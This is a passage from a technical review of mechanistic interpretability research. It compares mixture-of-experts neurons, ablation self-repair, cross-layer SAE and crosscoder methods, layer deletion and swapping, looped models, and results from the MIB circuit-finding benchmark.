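In language models, they found separate subspaces for syntax and meaning, but they tested these only by checking which sentences were close together in each subspace. They haven't yet shown that removing the syntax subspace damages syntax and spares meaning. Merely reordering the coordinates did poorly in language models, but this doesn't contradict the result for MLP neurons, because they used the penultimate layer's representation, averaged over tokens, which presumably comes from the residual stream and so has no privileged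 basis.

### Experts

Many recent language models divide their MLP layers further. In a mixture-of-experts model, such a layer consists of many smaller MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The layer's output is

y = Σ_i g_i E_i(x)

where E_i(x) is the output of expert i, and g_i is its routing weight, which is zero for experts the router didn't choose. An expert therefore can't directly affect tokens it doesn't receive. This makes experts more separate by design than the neurons of an ordinary, or dense, MLP layer.

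*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) found that neurons in the experts of mixture-of-experts models were less polysemantic than neurons in dense models. The researchers trained simple classifiers to recognise 58 concepts from a few neurons at a time in 12 models. One neuron from an expert was often nearly enough to recognise a concept, while one neuron from a dense model did much worse. The advantage was larger in models that use a smaller share of their experts per token. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) had found a similar advantage in toy models but left open whether it would hold in large ones.

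The comparison favours experts in two ways. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues used the best result from any expert in any layer, which gave them more candidates to choose from than a dense model does. They also tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, so the tokens were already partly sorted.

Herbst and colleagues then had a language model describe hundreds of experts, based on the 20 texts in which each expert made its largest contributions. Most descriptions worked well for identifying other texts on which the expert was active. The descriptions suggest that experts specialise in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, rather than in whole subjects such as biology. In a test of 30 experts on new prompts, the expert being tested was usually among the eight largest contributors in its layer to the expected word. The researchers measured contributions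 and didn't remove the experts, though they call the result causal evidence.

Other researchers dispute that experts have a single speciality. *RouterInterp* (2026) identified the 20 SAE features that best predict when the router will choose an expert, and found that these features usually had diverse meanings. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) argues that routing reflects the geometry of the model's hidden states, which need not match human categories. A description based on the texts where an expert contributes most may be accurate for those texts but miss much of what the expert does.

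Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, offer a way to reconcile these findings. They score each neuron by the size of its contribution over a set of texts:

score = ‖w‖ √(Σ_t (p_t n_t)²)

where n_t is the neuron's activation at token t, p_t is the routing weight of its expert, and w is its output direction. On a single token, an activation of 4, a routing weight of 0.25 and an output direction of length 2 give a score of 2.

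They selected the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer for domains such as code, medicine and mathematics. In six models, samples from the same domain shared 58–74% of these neurons, compared with 15–24% for samples from different domains. Many experts contained neurons for several domains, but in unequal proportions. For a typical domain, 13–23% of experts contained 66–83% of the neurons selected only for that domain, and the router sent these experts more text from that domain. So experts do specialise to some extent, but neurons for different domains are often found within the same expert. Format also affects which neurons are selected, as multiple-choice and free-form versions of the same kind of content shared only about 35% of their top neurons.

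### Why removing a part may have little effect

When researchers remove a part of a model, later parts may compensate, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model when they removed an attention layer during factual recall. Another attention layer contributed more to the answer, and late MLP layers that had been suppressing the answer suppressed it less. For middle layers, these changes made up for about 70% of the loss. The model was trained without dropout, the random disabling of units during training that Wang and colleagues had suspected was the cause of backup heads.

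Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual attention heads on ordinary text and found self-repair in several model families, especially in later layers. The repair was incomplete on average and varied widely between tokens, from almost none to more than the original loss.

Normalisation causes some of this repair. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final residual stream by a measure of its size, S. A head's output often points partly in the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing the head tends to shrink the stream. The model then divides by a smaller number, S′, which amplifies everything that remains. If all the other components stay the same,

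change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, S/S′ is 1.02, and the head's direct effect falls by 0.5. The logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. Normalisation has offset more than half of the loss, although no later head or neuron has responded. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, but they treat the figure as rough because it depends on how they handle extreme values.

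Self-repair can also happen through later neurons that normally lower the score of the token the head promotes. Once the head is removed, they lower it less. In Llama-7B, the neuron that did most to offset the loss of one head made up for at least 10% of that head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases studied. But the neurons responsible vary between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important for repairing a particular head on more than 16% of tokens.

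Finally, another head may take over the job. Rushing and Nanda speculate that an earlier part of the model signals that a task needs doing, and the first head able to do it also signals that it is done. Without that head, a later one would do the task. In support of this, they found that the backup heads in GPT-2 small also copy names in ordinary text. The backups also started copying names on the indirect-object task when the researchers gave them the residual stream that the Name Movers normally read.

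*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) measures normalisation, reduced suppression and backup responses separately. It also finds self-repair when the heads stay active but their weights are stored less precisely, so self-repair can occur without removing the heads entirely.

### A head that contributes 2.0 and seems to contribute 0.8

Suppose the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is 5.0, and one head directly contributes 2.0 of it. When we ablate that head, later heads increase their contributions by 1.2, so the logit difference falls by only 0.8, to 5.0 − 2.0 + 1.2 = 4.2. Rushing and Nanda measure self-repair as the change in the output minus the change in the head's direct effect, which here is −0.8 − (−2.0) = 1.2.

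| Question | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How much does the head itself add to the output? | direct effect | 2.0 |
| How much does the output depend on having this head? | ablation, also called the total effect | 0.8 |
| How much of the loss does the rest of the model make up? | self-repair | 1.2 |

The direct effect is not always the better measure of importance. A head that only influences where other heads attend may have a direct effect close to zero, even if the answer depends on it.

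To find backups, we have to remove more than one head. Suppose the backup heads contribute only 0.1 to the logit difference in the intact model. Removing them alone lowers it by 0.1, so they look unimportant. Removing them after the first head lowers it by 1.3, because the model also loses the 1.2 that they had restored. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses this idea to find the eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small. Ordinary ablation ranked a known backup above another head about 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Ranking heads by how much their importance grew after the Name Movers were removed raised this to 94%.

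But an ablation effect of 0.8 could also occur without any backups. Later heads might subtract 1.2 in the intact model in response to the 2.0 that the first head adds. Ablating the first head would then remove the subtraction too, for a net effect of only 0.8. To distinguish the two cases, we need to measure the later heads' contributions before and after the ablation. Backup heads would go from 0.1 to 1.3, while suppressing heads would go from −1.2 to 0. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much apparent self-repair is suppression of this kind.

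Either way, the head isn't fully modular, because removing it changes what other heads do. If there are backups, the function may still be modular at the level of a group of heads. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) shows how large such a group can be. Removing the five strongest induction heads in GPT-2 large had little effect on induction. Removing the whole group of 184 related heads, a quarter of the model's heads, eliminated induction but also badly damaged predictions on ordinary text.

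### Which units come closest to being modular

On this evidence, groups of MLP neurons come closest to doing separate jobs, because Han and colleagues found that removing a group from a large model mostly harmed performance in one domain. But they used the tasks to select these groups, and the four domains are very broad. Experts are more separate by design, but many serve several domains, and we still need double dissociations to show how separate their functions are. Individual heads often perform a recognisable operation, but different tasks use the same heads, and other heads can compensate for their loss. Whole layers are the least modular, because each contains neurons for several domains. Subspaces may separate jobs better than any of these, but the ablation evidence for them comes from recurrent networks.

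The small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed would be a good place to test whether each function belongs to one part of the architecture or is spread across several. In that model, one pair of weight pieces directs attention to recent tokens in several heads, and another pair directs attention to punctuation. Researchers could reduce attention to recent tokens either by removing the first pair's contribution in every head or by removing whole heads. They would adjust the two interventions to do equal damage to a task that depends on recent tokens, then compare how much each one damages a task that depends on punctuation. They would also do the reverse, targeting punctuation and measuring the damage to the recent-token task.

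If removing heads harmed the other task no more than removing pieces did, this would suggest that the functions are divided along the boundaries between heads. If removing pieces consistently spared the other task and removing heads didn't, the functions would cut across heads. The researchers should select the heads and pieces on one set of texts and test them on another, because there are many more ways to choose pieces than heads, and some choices will look selective by chance. They should also hold normalisation fixed and record how later heads respond, so that self-repair doesn't make one intervention look more selective than it is.

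## Do the same functions recur from layer to layer?

The 184 related heads that support induction in GPT-2 large must lie in at least ten layers, because each layer has only 20. Researchers draw opposite conclusions from this kind of repetition. If layers resemble each other, a method built for one should work on all, and a function understood in one layer should be easy to recognise in others. But an analyst may count one feature many times, or study only one layer's share of a computation that several layers perform together.

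Every transformer block has the same kinds of parts by design. Whether the same feature or function appears in more than one block depends on what the model learned.

### The same method on every layer

Because layers share the same structure, researchers can train the same kind of SAE on every layer, but the same settings don't work equally well on all of them. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used one SAE for each of the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, all with the same number of features and about 100 active at a time. On its task prompts, the SAEs left 6% of the variance unexplained in the first layer and 53% in layer 22. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports that some layers are also harder to reconstruct with transcoders, typically the middle ones. It therefore gives the transcoders for all layers a shared budget of active features. During training, a larger share of this budget went to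 the middle layers, and overall reconstruction improved.

### Features that stay in the stream

A block adds to the residual stream without erasing it, so a feature written in layer 5 may still be present in layer 15 even if no layer in between computes it again.

*Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky et al., 2025) traces where the features of Gemma 2 2B come from. For an SAE feature in the residual stream after a layer, the method looks for similar directions in SAEs trained on the stream before that layer and on the layer's attention and MLP outputs.

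| Similar feature before the layer | Similar feature in the layer's outputs | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | carried over from the previous layer |
| yes | yes | processed by this layer |
| no | yes | new in this layer |
| no | no | unexplained |

In layers 0 to 5, the origin of many features was unclear. The pattern was fairly stable from layer 6 to 15. After that, more features were carried over, and fewer new ones appeared after layer 18. To check that the matches were more than a resemblance, Laptev and colleagues removed a feature's closest match and tested whether the feature switched off. It did so much more often than when they removed a random one of the five closest matches.

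Features that persist across layers make circuits look more complicated than they are. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example in which two features are present in five successive layers and the model combines them into a third, present in the last three. Separate SAEs for each layer would find 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 features, where an ideal description would have three, and many of the connections between them would only show a feature causing itself one layer later.

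### One computation spread over two layers

Layers can also share the work of computing a feature. Consider two MLP layers in a row and ignore attention. If the stream starts as r, it ends as

r + m_1(r) + m_2(r + m_1(r))

Suppose the second layer's output hardly depends on the first layer's output, so that m_2(r + m_1(r)) ≈ m_2(r). Together, the two layers then produce approximately r + m_1(r) + m_2(r), as a single layer with twice as many neurons would. If a feature can be spread over several neurons within a layer, it can also be spread over neurons in both layers. This is one way cross-layer superposition could arise, and Lindsey and colleagues think it is especially natural in a model with more layers than the computation has steps.

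A crosscoder is an SAE that reads and reconstructs several layers at once. If x_l is the activation vector at layer l, the crosscoder computes one list of feature activations c for all the layers:

c = ReLU(Σ_l W_enc,l x_l + b_enc) and x̂_l = W_dec,l c + b_dec,l

Each feature i has a separate output direction d_i,l in every layer. Training minimises

Σ_l ‖x_l − x̂_l‖² + λ Σ_i c_i Σ_l ‖d_i,l‖

The penalty adds up the lengths of a feature's directions across layers and multiplies the sum by the feature's activation. A feature with activation 2 and a direction of length 1 in each of three layers contributes 2 × 3 = 6, before multiplying by λ. Three separate SAE features with the same activation and length would also contribute 6. Merging them therefore doesn't reduce the penalty, but it leaves room in the dictionary for two other features.

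Lindsey and colleagues compared a crosscoder with 18 separate SAEs on an 18-layer model. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder achieved a much lower loss, which suggests that the layers share a lot of structure. But each crosscoder feature needs weights for all 18 layers, and in large training runs the crosscoder took about twice as much computation to reach the same loss.

Most of its features were strongest in one layer and weaker in the layers before and after, though many had substantial weights in most of the model. Each feature's direction was generally more similar from layer to layer than chance would predict, but it still changed considerably, even where the feature remained strong. Matching features by direction, as Laptev and colleagues do, can therefore miss a feature that persists while its direction changes.

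This gradual growth doesn't prove cross-layer superposition, because one layer could compute the whole feature and the next could merely amplify it. Lindsey and colleagues say that circuit analysis would be needed to distinguish the two possibilities, and they present all these results as preliminary.

### Do crosscoder features depend on several layers?

A later survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), credits crosscoders with removing the duplicate features that complicate circuit analysis. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, are less convinced. They trained crosscoders on eight middle sites in each of four models and measured how much a feature's activation changed when they hid one site from the crosscoder. If s_l is the average relative change for site l, their score is

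functional coherence = Σ_l s_l / max_l s_l

If hiding one site changes a feature by 80%, hiding each of two others changes it by 40%, and hiding the rest has no effect, the score is (0.8 + 0.4 + 0.4) / 0.8 = 2. The maximum is 8. The average score was about 2, so the features depended on only about two sites. The same calculation with the lengths of the output directions gave more than 7, so the features wrote to nearly all the sites.

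A low score is weaker evidence against shared features than it may seem, because we would expect one even from a feature that persists perfectly. If all eight sites contain the same information, a crosscoder can read it from one and reconstruct the other seven. The poor results on other tests are harder to dismiss. The standard crosscoders reconstructed activations less accurately than separate SAEs in all four models, and in three of the models their features were much worse at identifying known categories, such as the topic of a news story.

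Demou and colleagues changed the crosscoder to build each feature's weights from a small set of patterns shared across layers. They also randomly hid each site 5% of the time during training, while still requiring the crosscoder to reconstruct it. The scores below are average F1 scores on six classification tasks, where 100 is perfect.

| Model | Separate SAEs | Standard crosscoder | Shared patterns | Shared patterns and hidden sites |
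|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

Hiding sites roughly doubled functional coherence but lowered the classification scores. In Pythia-410M, shared patterns alone left coherence at about 2 but gave the best score. A feature that depends on more layers therefore isn't necessarily more useful for classification. It may be more meaningful, since the most coherent features responded to things like US states and cities, and the least coherent to digits or punctuation. These results come from one training run per model and variant, and none of the crosscoders covered a model's full depth.

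### Decomposing only what is new

Another way to avoid duplicates is to keep a separate SAE for each layer but remove what an earlier layer already predicts. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, call the result a residualized SAE. They first fit a linear map with an offset from an earlier layer's activation to a later one, then train the later SAE only on the remainder:

remainder = x_later − (A x_earlier + c)

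where A is a matrix and c is now a constant vector. To reconstruct the later activation, they apply the map to the reconstruction of the earlier one and add the SAE's estimate of the remainder.

The tests covered four layers of Pythia-1.4B and three sets of layers in Gemma 2 9B, spaced 4, 6 or 8 layers apart. Every SAE had 65,536 features.

| Measure | Ordinary SAEs | Residualized SAEs |
|---|---|---|
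| Variance explained, Pythia | 82–90% | 78–86% |
| Increase in loss with all selected layers replaced, Gemma | 1.59–2.37 | 0.74–1.09 |
| Accuracy of classifiers using five features, Gemma | 86.5% | 90.1% |

The residualized SAEs explained less variance in Pythia, but in Gemma they harmed the model's predictions only about half as much as ordinary SAEs did. Poduval and colleagues conclude that ordinary SAEs use much of their capacity on information that later layers merely carry over from earlier ones. But even the better reconstructions are far from faithful, since they increase the loss by 0.74, which roughly halves the geometric mean probability that the model gives to the correct token.

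The comparison somewhat favors residualized SAEs. Each reconstruction after the first can use the active features of all the earlier SAEs as well as its own, plus the information in the matrix A, while an ordinary SAE reconstructs each layer from that layer's features alone.

The advantage also depends on the number of active features. In Pythia, Poduval and colleagues replaced all four layers at once, so errors in one layer affected the next. Ordinary SAEs did better with very few active features, and residualized SAEs did better with 160 or 320. When every SAE instead received activations from the unmodified model, the residualized ones did better throughout. With 320 active features, the loss was 2.40, compared with 2.26 for the original model.

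Ordinary SAEs were usually better at removing a misleading cue from a classifier without damaging the information the classifier needed. This is a reason to keep both kinds, since a researcher may still want to remove a feature that was carried over from an earlier layer.

### Deleting and swapping layers

A feature can persist from layer to layer even if no two layers do the same thing, so researchers have to intervene on the layers themselves to find out whether functions recur.

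*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) deleted one layer at a time and found that only the first was crucial. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy without retraining. This range can't include the first layer, because deleting or moving it was catastrophic. Swapping the last two layers also badly damaged Pythia models, but not GPT-2 models.

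In the middle of the models, swapping two layers did less damage than deleting one. A successful swap shows that the order of neighbouring layers matters little, but not that they do the same job. In the example with two MLP layers, the result r + m_1(r) + m_2(r) is the same in either order, even if one layer handles grammar and the other handles dates.

*No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) distinguishes swapping two layers from replacing one with a copy of the other. Replacement is closer to a test of shared function, because one of the original layers no longer runs. Garcia tried replacement on all 276 pairs of layers in GPT-2 medium and measured the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence. For layers 4 and 5, the average divergence was 0.036 in whichever direction of replacement was worse. Most of the easily replaceable pairs were in layers 4 to 8, while every pair that included the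 first or last layer had a divergence above 2.

The preprint's figures for layers 4 and 5 are inconsistent. It gives 0.001 as the average of the two directions, but if the larger value is 0.036 and neither is negative, the average must be at least 0.018. A small effect from replacement also doesn't by itself show that two layers share a function. If deleting layer 4 changes little, putting layer 5 in its place may change little too, even if the two layers do different things. Replacement would have to do clearly less damage than deletion to be evidence of a shared function.

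Similar activations are also weak evidence that layers perform the same function. Garcia removed a layer from Qwen3-8B, choosing it either by how similar the layers' activations were or by how well the layers could be swapped. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by 9.6% when the choice was based on similarity and by 2.5% when it was based on swapping. Neighbouring layers have similar activations partly because the residual stream carries most of its content forward, even when the layers add different things to it.

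Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, show that the answer depends on the test. They evaluated about 53,000 models with groups of layers removed. Without repair, the best layers to remove were in separate places. When they replaced the missing layers with a linear map, removing one continuous block was best. A linear map can thus make up for some of what neighbouring layers do together, which fits the finding that later activations are partly predictable from earlier ones. This doesn't show that each layer in the block does the same thing.

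### Stages of processing

Lad and colleagues propose that a model's layers go through four stages, based on these interventions and on measurements in eight models.

| Stage | What the layers do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | combine nearby tokens into words and names | attention is mostly local, and deleting the first layer is catastrophic |
| Feature engineering | build features from the context | classifiers can read more from the stream, but it predicts the next token poorly |
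| Prediction ensembling | turn features into candidates for the next token | neurons that promote particular tokens appear |
| Residual sharpening | remove candidates and features that are no longer useful | neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them |

The first layer differs from the middle ones because later layers depend on it to prepare their input. In Pythia, attention and the MLP run in parallel within each block, so the first MLP layer receives information only about the current token. Lad and colleagues describe it as an extension of the embedding. The last layers differ because they must produce a specific prediction, and few or no layers remain to correct a mistake. In the middle layers, many components contribute to the residual stream in parallel, so losing one layer often does limited damage. Training with dropout may have added to this redundancy in GPT-2.

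Studies of features find a similar order. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found that SAE features active on a large share of tokens are mostly structural in early layers, relate to meaning in the middle layers, and carry signals about the output in the last layers. The changes that Laptev and colleagues found in Gemma are also consistent with separate phases. But Lad and colleagues stress that the boundaries are fuzzy and that several stages can occur at once. The stages describe averages over many tokens, so they don't show that any particular head or neuron has a counterpart in the next layer.

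### Models that use the same layers again

Some recent models repeat layers by design, passing the residual stream through the same block several times. A model that runs a block of four layers eight times performs 32 layers of computation with four sets of weights.

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) studied four looped models in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*. Each layer's attention patterns were similar from one pass to the next, up to the number of passes used in training. In Ouro and Parcae, both trained with loops from the start, every pass went through stages like those of a comparable ordinary model. In a Llama model converted to use loops, the repeated layers performed the middle stages on each pass, while separate layers at the beginning and end handled the rest. The fourth model, Huginn, did not resemble any known ordinary model.

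Such models reuse the same weights on every pass, so a researcher needs to analyse a head's weights only once, though the head's inputs may change between passes. In the converted Llama model, the activations at each layer soon settled near a fixed value, so a dictionary of features learned on one pass might work on later ones. In Ouro, the activations kept drifting, and the stages changed when the model ran for more passes than in training.

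Blayney and colleagues measured broad properties, such as how widely attention is spread, rather than the function of individual heads. In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) examined eight looped models and described the analysis of such models as still at an early stage.

### One site, every site or a unit that spans layers

A single site is a reasonable choice for detecting a concept that persists, provided the layer is deep enough for the model to have formed the concept. A researcher who moves to another layer should learn a new direction there, because the direction that represents the concept may have changed.

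Tracing a computation requires covering every layer involved, and training a separate SAE for each layer remains the safer default. Separate SAEs make circuits longer, but they distinguish steps that a unit spanning several layers could merge. Residualized SAEs are worth using when a researcher wants to replace several layers at once, though the researcher then has to look up a feature inherited from an earlier layer in that layer's dictionary.

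Units that span layers help most when copies of the same feature would otherwise fill much of the graph, as in the Copenhagen example for cross-layer transcoders. Researchers could check whether the shorter graph leaves out steps that the model uses by removing the feature from the residual stream at one intermediate layer and seeing whether later layers restore it. If they do, the model is computing or reinforcing the feature again.

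## Which units account for a behaviour with the fewest parts?

Published circuits vary greatly in size. The circuit for "Mary and John" has 26 heads, the neuron circuits for verb agreement have about 200 neurons, and a weight-sparse model uses 12 nodes to close a string. We can't conclude much from these numbers, because a head can carry far more information than a neuron, and the circuits explain different behaviours in different models. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, compares several kinds of unit on the same tasks and models.

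### Tasks, models and tracks

| Task | Example |
|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | completing the sentence about Mary and John |
| Arithmetic | "What is the sum of 13 and 25?" |
| Multiple choice | a box is brown; which of four options gives its colour? |
| Science questions | how does a tiger get its stripes? (an easy and a hard set) |

Researchers had already studied the first two tasks extensively. Mueller and colleagues added the other two because those had been studied little or not at all. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-2 small is used only for the first task, because a circuit for a task the model can't do would explain nothing.

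The benchmark has two tracks. The first tests whether a method can find the components and connections that produce a behaviour. The second tests whether it can find where a vector inside the model holds a particular quantity, such as the digit carried in an addition.

### Putting circuits of different grain on one scale

An edge is one component's contribution, through the residual stream, to the input of one later component. Researchers can therefore ablate the edge from a head to one MLP layer and leave the head's effect on all other components intact. Ablating the head as a node removes all its edges.

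To compare the two kinds of circuit, Mueller and colleagues convert both into a weighted edge count:

size = Σ (coordinates of u in the circuit) / (all coordinates of u)

The sum runs over the circuit's edges, and u is the component where each edge starts. Suppose a head's output has 768 coordinates and 100 later components can read it. If a circuit needs only two of these connections, they add 2 to the sum. Including the whole head as a node adds 100. Including only 192 of its coordinates adds 25, because a quarter of the output still goes to all 100 components. Dividing the sum by the number of edges in the whole model gives k, the circuit's size as a share of the model.

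The benchmark scores a method by a whole series of circuits, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, so that nobody has to pick a cut-off. If f(C_k) is the faithfulness of the circuit of size k, the circuit-model distance is

distance = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk, for k from 0 to 1

The score is the area between the faithfulness curve and a horizontal line at 1, and lower is better. Everything outside the circuit takes its value from a paired input with a different answer.

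Random circuits score about 0.75 on most tasks. A method would score exactly 0.75 if its circuits recovered nothing with half of the edges and everything with all of them. The score gives little weight to very small circuits because they occupy little of the horizontal axis. A method that needs 1% of the edges scores less than 0.01 worse than one that needs 0.1%, although its circuits are ten times as large. The score therefore distinguishes well between methods that need 5% and 50% of a model, but it is a poor test of whether a person could read the resulting circuits.

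### Edges beat nodes, partly because of how the benchmark counts

Edge circuits came out ahead on every combination of task and model. The figures below are for methods that rank units with integrated gradients.

| Task and model | Edges | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| Indirect object, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 | 0.18 |
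| Multiple choice, Gemma 2 2B | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| Easy science questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| Hard science questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.22 | 0.67 |

For comparison, a method would score about 0.03 if its circuits recovered nothing with 2% of the edges and everything with 5% or more. Llama's node circuits were barely better than random ones on the science questions.

Mueller and colleagues think node circuits do poorly because each node brings in many edges. That is a disadvantage if most of those edges don't matter for the task. But it also follows from the counting rule, and node circuits would do better under a rule that counted components.

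The benchmark ran its node methods on individual coordinates of the components' outputs, because a single whole head or MLP layer would exceed the size limit for the smallest circuits. It therefore compared circuits made of selected connections, which carry whole vectors, with circuits made of selected coordinates, which go to every component that reads them. We can't tell from this comparison how circuits of whole heads would have done.

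The ranking also depends on the aim. Edges are better for matching a model's behaviour with few connections, but not always for finding the units that most help its performance. The benchmark measures how well a method finds these helpful units by the area under the faithfulness curve, where higher is better. On multiple choice, nodes score higher than edges in both Llama (1.87 against 1.05) and Gemma (1.71 against 1.64).

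### Finding one variable: the carried digit

A circuit shows which parts are involved in a computation. To test what one of them represents, Mueller and colleagues use interchange interventions, a form of activation patching in which the researcher uses an explicit hypothesis to predict the new output before patching.

Suppose we hypothesize that a model adds 17 and 25 the way children learn to, by adding 7 and 5, writing 2 and carrying 1 into the tens column.

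1. Run the model on 30 + 47, where nothing is carried, and store a vector from the residual stream.
2. Run it on 17 + 25 and replace the part of the vector that supposedly holds the carry with its value from the first run.
3. Check the answer. With a carry of 0, the hypothesis predicts 1 + 2 = 3 in the tens column, so the model should now answer 32 instead of 42.

The score is the percentage of such pairs on which the model gives the predicted answer.

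The difficult part is deciding which part of the vector to replace. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a subspace in which the swap has the predicted effect. It looks for k directions u_1, …, u_k, all of length 1 and at right angles to each other, and swaps only what lies along them:

h_new = h + Σ_i (u_i · h′ − u_i · h) u_i

where h is the vector from the run being changed and h′ the one from the other run. For example, take a single direction u = (0.6, 0.8), with h = (1, 2) and h′ = (3, −1). The values along u are 2.2 and 1.0, so the method adds −1.2 × (0.6, 0.8) and gets (0.28, 1.04). That vector has the value 1.0 along u and is otherwise unchanged.

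The alternatives start from a fixed set of units and learn only which to swap. The benchmark tests this with the vector's coordinates, its principal components (the directions in which activations vary most) and SAE features. It also swaps the entire vector as a baseline.

### The ranking depends on the layer

The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, first as an average over layers and then for the best layer. The last column is from an additional test in which a method has to change a city's continent without changing its country or language.

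| What the method swaps | Answer letter, easy science | Position of the answer, easy science | Carried digit | Continent of a city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS subspace | 88 / 99 | 74 / 84 | 54 / 65 | 75 / 83 |
| Selected coordinates | 85 / 100 | 69 / 82 | 47 / 58 | 68 / 80 |
| Selected principal components | 84 / 100 | 72 / 83 | 37 / 56 | 62 / 74 |
| Selected SAE features | 74 / 94 | 55 / 67 | 38 / 55 | 64 / 72 |
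| Whole vector | 68 / 100 | 47 / 72 | 35 / 45 | 53 / 62 |

DAS scores highest in every column when averaged over layers. At the best layer, three other methods beat it on the answer letter, including the crude method of swapping the whole vector. This is little evidence about units, because the whole vector at the last layer and token determines the next word, so swapping it must change the answer. On the last two variables, SAE features score slightly higher than principal components when averaged over layers, but slightly lower at the best layer.

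The average penalises a method for layers where the model may not represent the variable at all. The best-layer score is more relevant because it shows whether the unit can isolate the variable anywhere, but picking the highest of many scores favours results that are high by chance. The more robust findings are that DAS usually does best and that SAE features don't improve on plain coordinates in either column. DAS's lead is unsurprising, since it is the only method that learns its directions from the hypothesis.

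The results for the carried digit are worse than they look, because a method can succeed on half of the test pairs without finding a carry. In one such pair, the sums are 17 + 75 = 92 and 11 + 71 = 82. Removing the carry from the first sum gives 82, but so does copying the tens digit from the second answer. When Mueller and colleagues used random pairs, which distinguish removing the carry from copying the digit, the alignment failed completely. In Gemma, no method did better than chance on the carried digit. These models may not carry digits at all, or they may represent the carry in a way that no set of directions can capture.

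For the sentence about Mary and John, the variables are the position and the identity of the repeated name, which the four S-Inhibition heads of GPT-2 small pass on. Mueller and colleagues first fitted a formula to the logit difference between the two names:

0.048 + 2.005 p + 0.768 t

where p is 1 normally and −1 when an intervention inverts the position signal, and t does the same for the identity signal. The difference is normally about 2.8. Inverting the position alone should bring it to −1.2, so that the model prefers the wrong name.

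They then looked for the parts of the heads that carry each signal. Using whole heads, they assigned position to heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 and identity to head 8.10, with mean squared errors of 2.45 and 2.82. Using learned subspaces of the heads instead reduced the errors to 2.20 and 2.08. Parts of heads are therefore better units than whole heads in this case, but the fit is still rough. Even an error of 2.08 means that predictions are typically off by about 1.4. The split between heads isn't clean either, since head 7.9, which was assigned to position, fits the identity signal on its own as well as head 8.10 does.

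### Why the result on SAE features doesn't rank MLP neurons

Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE features are no better than "neurons", by which they mean single coordinates of any hidden vector. In this track, the vectors come from the residual stream or, for the indirect-object task, from attention heads. The result still counts against SAEs, because the coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning and SAE features should have improved on them. The track doesn't test MLP neurons, so it doesn't show how they would compare with SAE features or with these coordinates.

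Coordinates can be good enough for isolating a variable and still be a poor choice for a short explanation. Arora and colleagues found that MLP neurons and SAE features both give far smaller circuits than the coordinates of MLP outputs do. The result from the benchmark's second track is compatible with this finding because that track doesn't reward small sets of units. The training that selects coordinates has no penalty for selecting many, and DAS uses 16 directions for the carry but half of the stream's dimensions (2,048 in Llama) for the answer letter. If a variable occupies 500 coordinates, a method that may swap all 500 can succeed, while a circuit limited to 200 units would fail.

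No one has yet added MLP neurons to the second track and plotted accuracy against the number of units swapped. So far, the evidence that behaviour is concentrated in a few neurons comes mainly from studies of subject-verb agreement.

### The 2025 shared task

The organisers of BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing language models, used the benchmark for an open competition. Three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits, and a fourth submitted two methods for locating variables (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*).

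One team averaged the edge scores of four existing methods. In GPT-2 small, the averaged scores gave an area under the faithfulness curve of 2.43 on the indirect-object task, compared with 1.85 for the best single attribution method. Another team noticed that the same edge can help on some examples and hurt on others, so they removed edges whose effect changed sign when they resampled the training data. This brought the circuit-model distance on the same task to 0.02, but the benchmark's attribution methods had already reached 0.03, so there was little room for improvement.

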